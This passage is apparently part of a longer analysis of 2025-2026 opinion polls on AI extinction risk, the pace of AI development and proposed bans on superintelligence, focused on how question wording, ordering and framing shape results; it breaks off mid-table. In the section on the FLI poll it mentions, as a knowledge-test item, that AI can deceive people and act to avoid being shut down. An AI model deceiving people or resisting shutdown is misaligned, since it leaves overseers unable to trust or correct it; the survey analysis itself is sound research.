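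Better surveys would help too. AI Impacts could keep its old questions, so results stay comparable, and add one that separates extinction from disempowerment and specifies a time frame. It could also ask respondents how likely they think each step of the argument is, which would show whether they doubt that superintelligence is coming or that it would be hostile. Its latest published answers date from December 2024, so even repeating the same questions would show whether the events of 2026 have changed what most researchers believe.

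## What the public says about the danger and the pace

Polls can show what voters would accept from their governments, and whether people would give the consent that FLI's 2025 statement requires. They can't establish how dangerous superintelligence is, because most respondents know less about AI than the researchers who disagree about the danger. In the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, pollsters ran six large national surveys of Americans on AI's dangers, its pace or both.

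### How worried Americans are

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

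A Public First poll for Politico earlier that month asked people to rate the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Both articles say about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk, but the first three groups add up to 63%.

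In October, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). About as many (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing inequality (54%).

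People who worry about survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than an AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll with the same ranking, and the researchers in the Cybernews survey also named malicious use most often. The 73% is therefore not clear evidence of support for laws against loss of control, because many of those people might care more about keeping powerful models away from criminals and hostile governments.

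### How much slower people want AI to go

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, which measures support for restraint more directly than asking whether AI is moving too fast. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said good and 13% said bad. Nearly a third were unsure or didn't answer, even though 69% said they had been following the subject in the news.

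Support for a halt to AI development depends on the alternatives people are given. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. CBS News found that very few people would stop AI completely, while in a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause.

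Quinnipiac's option to stop could also mean only a short pause, since a company could evaluate a model in a few weeks and resume, much as OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. By contrast, FLI's condition of broad scientific agreement could take decades to meet. These polls were about slowing or pausing AI development in general, so they don't show how many Americans would support the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

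| Poll | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | How concerned are you about AI? | 38% very, 42% somewhat |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
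| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | 1,202 | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
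| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

(The questions in the table are close paraphrases.)

AP-NORC and ABC used randomly recruited panels, which is the better method, while the YouGov polls relied on people who volunteer to take surveys. Both kinds of poll found widespread worry, so the recruitment method is unlikely to explain it.

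### Did 2026 change people's minds?

The table doesn't show that concern fell between Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll (80%) and September (73%), because the March figure measures concern about AI for any reason and the September figure measures only concern about human survival.

SmarterArticles mistakenly treats two poll figures as comparable. It notes that 53% of Americans thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, cites the 63% in Politico's poll a year later, and concludes that the September warnings had moved opinion. But the 63% includes everyone who saw only a moderate risk, and people can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain".

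Fear of catastrophe was widespread long before the Hugging Face break-in. In the October 2025 poll, 63% also thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten the future of humanity. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

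Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are better evidence of change.

| Repeated question | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in your daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70% in March |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74% in March |
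| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in mid-2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39% in September |

The largest changes came before the summer. Quinnipiac's March poll, published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen 11 points in a year. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which accounted for most of the net change, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%.

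Between March and September, despite the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, the figure barely moved. The two polls have margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference between them is about

$$\sqrt{3.3^2+3.5^2}\approx 4.8 \text{ points.}$$

A two-point fall could easily be chance. So could the three-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos recorded between August and September, although it took the figure to its highest level since polling on the question began in March.

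Gallup's longer series looks more like a return to an earlier level. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that opinion of AI had improved by 2025 before worsening again. Adults under 30 are the exception. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen by five or six points to produce the overall 2026 figure.

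The Pew Research Center's figure rose almost entirely in one jump, reaching 52% by August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 50% in 2025, although SmarterArticles describes it as rising steadily since 2021.

People also wanted AI to be developed cautiously well before the break-in. In 2025, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). That December, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In May 2026, 71% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

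None of the repeated questions in the table is about survival, so they can't show whether fear about it grew in 2026. Most people already had that fear, and the events of the summer may have mattered more by giving them a reason to talk about it than by increasing it.

### Party, sex and age

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but the gap is smaller when people who are only somewhat concerned are included. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, while 89% and 78% were at least somewhat concerned. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and ABC found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction.

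The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, which compared people by their 2024 vote. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The share who thought it almost certain was the same in both groups. Harris voters were more likely to favour a pause, with 58% for it and 28% for continuing, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters.

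The president, who calls extinction fears a hoax, has not persuaded most of his own voters. In October, though, 80% of Republicans who identify with his movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This partisan gap of 65 points was large, but it was the smallest of the eight. It may have widened, because AI has since become a daily subject of argument between Trump and his opponents.

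Women are more worried than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and 56% of women and 45% of men said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Men are also more likely than women to want the United States to lead on AI, by 50% to 36% in a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026).

In the Quinnipiac University (2025) release, the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal said that people with lower incomes tend to see AI as a threat, while people with higher incomes tend to see it as a benefit. A year later, 16% of people in households earning more than $200,000 were very excited about AI, compared with 4% in households earning under $50,000.

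The evidence on age is less consistent. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over were unhappy with the pace, according to Pointer (2026) in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 call AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that, among registered voters, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. Older people may have been thinking of chatbots replacing bank staff, and younger people of what the companies would build next. In Quinnipiac's March poll, age made almost no difference to general concern.

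Young people's hostility to AI may have more to do with distrust of business than with fear for jobs. Polls differ on whether the young are the most worried about jobs. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce job opportunities, more than any other generation. Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to cut the number of jobs over ten years, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. The share of young people with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

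CBS News reports that optimists and pessimists about AI in its poll differed in whether they expected it to take jobs, and that people's views did not closely follow age or party.

### Why people use what they fear

In early 2026, 67% of Americans told Annenberg that they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Quinnipiac found that 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85% of chatbot users called chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

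This is partly because the answers concern different systems. A chatbot that drafts a letter badly does little harm, and the user can check the result. The survival questions are about systems that don't exist yet. Evan Hubinger likewise fears superintelligence much more than today's models.

People also judge AI's effect on their own lives separately from its effect on the country. ABC found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, while 50% think it is good for them personally. Quinnipiac found that 70% expect AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers are concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. If AI does reduce employment widely, some of the unconcerned workers must be wrong, though a person can expect to keep their own job and still expect AI to make it hard for their children to find one.

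Giving up AI would achieve very little for any one person. Suppose that 200 million people use chatbots and that, if they all stopped, the industry would slow down enough to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If each person contributed equally, one person's boycott would cut the risk by

$$\frac{0.01}{200{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{20 \text{ billion}}.$$

Hardly anyone would give up a useful tool to make themselves safer by that amount. (Someone who valued all eight billion lives equally would count giving up a chatbot as saving 0.4 of a life on average, a large benefit for a small sacrifice, but few people think that way.) A law that slowed every company would be worth much more to the person using the tool, so it's consistent to use AI every day and vote to restrain it. The Associated Press interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments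 and wants the government to protect children from it.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The knowledgeable group was also more excited about AI, and it contained only about 200 people. These figures are only partial evidence on whether using AI makes people less afraid, because knowledge is a rough stand-in for use and people who are already frightened may read more about the subject.

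SmarterArticles offers a less flattering explanation, that people agree with alarming statements without believing them in a way that affects what they do. It notes that AI was not among the 16 subjects in Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries. That is weak evidence, since Gallup chose the list and respondents couldn't add to it. Protest turnout is stronger evidence. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The one in six Americans who say they are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity are probably not certain of it in the way they are certain of everyday facts.

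### Distrust of the companies and of the government

Only 3% of Americans have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% have little or none, according to Quinnipiac. Yet when Public First asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity, about half of respondents said the warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing. It makes sense to believe a distrusted person who speaks against their own interests, such as a tobacco executive who says that cigarettes are dangerous.

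Distrust of the companies leads to strong support for outside rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed this. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards.

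Annenberg found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% agreed. By October the share was about two thirds of Americans and 54% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of the full ABC report. The questions differ slightly, but the summer's events don't seem to have changed opinion on regulation much either.

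The public wants the government to regulate AI but doubts it can do so well. Fox News reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has been fairly steady since 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party on AI, and the ABC poll found 49%. Democrats led Republicans by 26% to 19% in October, after the two parties had been roughly level in April. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their party would handle AI better.

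This helps explain why such large majorities have produced so little legislation. A candidate who promises to regulate AI agrees with most voters, but gains little if those voters expect neither party to regulate it well.

### The public compared with AI experts

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Pew also found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. Just over half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of experts.

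Pew found that similar shares of the public (58%) and experts (56%) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better. But they also earn their living from it, and people who think AI will be bad for the country are less likely to choose a career in it. Pew collected the data in 2024, well before the events of 2026.

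Pew compared views on AI's effects in general. On extinction, the public and the experts could be closer than they appear. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. Many of them would presumably describe the risk as at least "moderate", as 63% of Americans did in the Politico poll. The two groups probably differ most at the top of the scale, because very few researchers consider the destruction of humanity almost certain.

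### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. The United States and Italy were highest, at about 50%, and South Korea was lowest, at 16%. In India, 89% trusted their government to regulate AI effectively.

Ipsos surveyed China in 2024, which Pew did not, and found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap is probably smaller, because Ipsos's online sample in China consists mostly of city dwellers who are richer and better educated than average. Neither survey asked about human survival. People who like AI products may still fear losing control of a much stronger system, as many American chatbot users do.

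In a Russian online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18% called them definitely justified and 41% somewhat justified, a total of 59%, which the article rounds up to "over 60%". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% had no answer.

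That is close to the 63% of Americans who thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to become uncontrollable, but the Russian statement was easier to accept, since a fear can be justified even if the feared event is unlikely. The age pattern also differed from that in most of the American polls. Among Russians over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30.

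## How wording and framing change the answers

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked likely voters several questions about holding back more powerful AI (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In response to one, 82% agreed that companies should avoid building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures.

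The 82% and the 21% come from the same poll of 1,007 voters, taken over two days. The answers are consistent because the questions differed. A campaigner for a ban could honestly quote the first figure and an opponent the second, but anyone who saw only one would badly misjudge what the voters wanted.

Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, which reports a May 2026 poll, includes the warning that "question wording and order can influence results". The size of that influence is harder to establish. The most reliable way to measure it is to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the same sample. Comparing polls by different firms gives much weaker evidence. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% said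 yes. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans almost the same question that April, and 70% said yes. The wording barely changed, so most of the 15-point gap must come from the samples, the methods or three months of news about ChatGPT.

### Wording, order and the habit of agreeing

Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. The Rethink Priorities poll didn't use that phrase, and 48% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that the phrase made people imagine a hostile machine, which is plausible. But its poll also offered more possible answers, so the phrase probably explains only part of the difference.

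Survey questions that leave out a time limit can make fear of AI look more immediate than it is. In 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame, and 44% said somewhat or very likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked 1,004 likely voters about a sentence that closely follows its Statement on Superintelligence. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 24% were unsure and 9% disagreed. Respondents had already chosen between six pairs of statements about AI, with 80% picking one that began "AI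 should serve people, not replace them", and had just rated two principles about keeping humans in charge. People who have just said that humans must stay in control may feel inconsistent if they then reject a prohibition. FLI published results for only one order of questions, so nobody can tell how many points the earlier questions added.

That poll also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with each principle. This format is prone to agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The bias can't fully explain the answers, because the prohibition drew less agreement than the two principles before it (83% and 85%) or the two after it (83% and 76%). The AI Policy Institute used the same format for its 82% result. It included the strongest objection with most of its policy questions, but not with that one.

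A simple check would be to give half the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. If 30% agreed with it, the two shares would add up to 112%, so at least 12% of people would have agreed with whichever version they were shown. The 82% would then overstate considered support.

People also answer differently depending on what they think AI is. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces, and music recommendation services, though it also mentioned military uses. About 27% of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. At nearly the same time, FLI's pollsters gave a very different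 description and asked about a far more powerful system.

### What people read before FLI's poll

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. Respondents were told that expert-level AI could pursue complex goals by itself and perform as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or running a company's strategy. They were told that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design even better AI.

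Respondents then read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI rapidly, "potentially within months or even weeks". At the end of the description, they read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks".

The final sentence is balanced, but the claim about speed is one-sided. Researchers disagree about whether AI could improve itself that quickly, and respondents read only about those who think it could. A reader who accepted the claim would have had good reason to demand safeguards early, because there might be no time to add them later. But even after reading it, few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The claim may therefore have had little effect on their answers, though confirming that would require running the poll without it.

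Respondents also rated possible reasons for and against developing superhuman AI and found them about equally persuasive: 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called human extinction a good reason not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, they rated these reasons before giving their overall position.

| View of how to develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
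|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Bought in" to development under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

(The remaining respondents were ambiguous or unsure.)

Bryson Gillette classed people who gave either of the first two answers as not "bought in", and those who wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible as "bought in". The headline figure of 64% for superhuman AI is the share who were not "bought in". Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

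The 64% combines people who reject the goal with people who would accept it under a condition. Together, the conditional group and those already "bought in" make up 50%, who would allow superhuman AI at some point. Altman and Brockman, who said in November 2026 that they wanted proof of adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold, might well have counted as not "bought in". A better summary is that most Americans don't want companies to build superhuman AI under present conditions, and a little under a third want nobody to build it at all.

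Some of the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI may dislike all AI, and the extra abilities in the description may have mattered little to them. A similar share in the Eom survey, 27%, said creating AI of any kind was wrong. But the share who said "never" was 13 points lower for expert-level AI, so the kind of system clearly mattered to others.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports the 64% result correctly and spells out both answers. FLI campaigns for a prohibition, so it has an interest in a high figure. It also published the full descriptions so readers can judge the poll for themselves, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys.

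FLI's summary also says that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% were not "bought in", compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to give those answers, so the scoring produces some of the link between knowledge and caution. It probably doesn't produce the whole link, because the 16-item test also covered ordinary abilities such as translation. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge, and 46% of self-described advanced or expert users supported unrestricted development.

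Those ratings also illustrate how loosely people use the word "support". In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least

$$73\% + 64\% - 100\% = 37\%$$

must have supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and regulated development afterwards, but a politician who counted each figure as a separate mandate would count these people twice.

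### A ban compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute had found a similar majority two years earlier. In September 2023 it commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, and 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox.

Support was slightly higher in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reports support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. Data for Progress released the results on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, so the reaction to his warning is very unlikely to explain them.

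| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | Regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, autumn 2025 | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only if safe, 16% "bought in" |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
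| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

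The questions in the polls from 2023 to September 2026 differ too much to treat the change from 63% to 68% as a slow rise in support. Even if the wording matched, a five-point difference between two firms' polls would prove little.

The 63% and the 21% in the June poll are consistent if many voters prefer mandatory safety measures to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. These voters choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation, but not when safety measures are an option. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them (66% + 63% − 100%) had exactly that order of preference, and the true share is probably much higher. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry.

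The institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% supported a ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety, security and job protections.

But the wording of the choice between a ban and safety measures somewhat favored the safety measures. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the guardrails would deal with extreme risks, such as bioweapons made with AI's help and systems that escape human control. Respondents who believed this had little reason to want a ban. People who want to ban superintelligence say nobody knows how to build guardrails that would work against it. The proposed ban also covered every system more powerful than today's, a much broader category than superintelligence. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would ban superintelligence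 if they thought the guardrails might fail.

The Data for Progress result has the opposite weakness, because people had to judge several measures at once. Besides the permanent ban and the pause until safety rules exist, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. A voter who mainly wanted safety rules could support the package because of the pause. The 68% figure doesn't show how many people would support the permanent ban by itself, or how many would choose it over strict regulation.

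One pollster can find two-thirds in favour of banning machines that outperform everyone while CBS News finds that very few people would stop AI completely, because a person can support that ban and still want to keep chatbots and medical AI. CBS also offered the option of slowing down, which attracts people who would choose a halt only if the alternative were carrying on as before.

The AI Policy Institute tested how far support for oversight depends on the question by asking eight versions. Some offered a choice between two approaches, and others asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The 19-point gap reflects differences between the policies as well as the wording. Respondents still favored oversight by at least five to two in every version, so the direction of public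 opinion is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Do counterarguments reduce support?

The available polls mostly suggest that support for a pause holds up when people hear an objection. After the 2023 pause letter, YouGov asked about a pause in three ways and found between 58% and 61% in favour, with 60% for the version that included a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities worded its question more neutrally. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000 in one version, and added that other leaders disagreed. Of the 2,444 adults in its sample, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it. Support was noticeably lower than in YouGov's polling, although the two firms' samples also differed.

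In its 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute presented the argument about falling behind China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

In each of these polls, people read a sentence or two and answered immediately. A campaign against a bill would repeat its objections for months, have politicians whom voters already trust make them, and probably find more effective objections than the polls used. The polls show that support for restraint can survive a brief objection, but a campaign would be a much harder test.

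### What people raise themselves

People can say extinction is likely when a pollster mentions it but hardly think about it otherwise. Salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects what people do, is a better guide to how they will vote than these answers.

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the US polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults in March and April 2026 how they felt about AI and recorded their spoken answers. It put the largest group, 33%, in a "concerned but mixed" category. The most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Human extinction was not among them, but a few people came close to the worry about losing control, without using the word "extinction", when they remarked that even AI's builders didn't seem to feel in control.

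The study's later questions are much less useful for finding out what people think unprompted. The interviewers quoted an AI executive's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, then asked how this made people feel about AI. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers.

Slingshot also asked twice about AI in war. The interviewers first described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and most answers were sceptical. They then told people that the US military said it had used AI to identify 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, and support was the most common response. Some people may accept a particular use after rejecting the general idea. But the interviewers had also switched from a company's ethical objection to an example of military effectiveness, so the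 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about a specific use.

In an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 4% of people picked AI from a list as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% picked nuclear war. This result is sometimes cited as evidence that fear of AI is rare, but the other 96% didn't necessarily dismiss the danger. Someone who thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI to end humanity had to choose nuclear war. The poll's question about daily life is a better measure of how much AI is on people's minds, and 72% said they worried little or not at all about its negative effects.

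The best recent evidence comes from a poll by the online magazine The Argument, which asked 3,008 registered voters both how likely AI was to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

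These figures allow a further comparison. About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and listed AI as a top issue, and about 4% listed AI without expecting extinction. So AI was a top issue for roughly

$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{73} \approx 5\%$$

of those who did and did not think extinction likely. Rounding makes both percentages uncertain, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether someone treated it as a priority.

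The headline's phrase "don't care" is too harsh. A person worried about rent and medical bills may reasonably choose those when allowed to name only two issues, especially if they expect no candidate to do much about AI. They may also think the danger is decades away. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks opinion could change quickly if people saw AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls failed to predict how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Slingshot, Rethink Priorities and Argument polls predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't measure how salient the danger became afterwards.

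### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction serves AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Two had 3,000 and 4,800 participants in the United States, and the third had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain.

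Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

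Reading headlines about AI causing extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

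The results for present harms varied.

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of present harms | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
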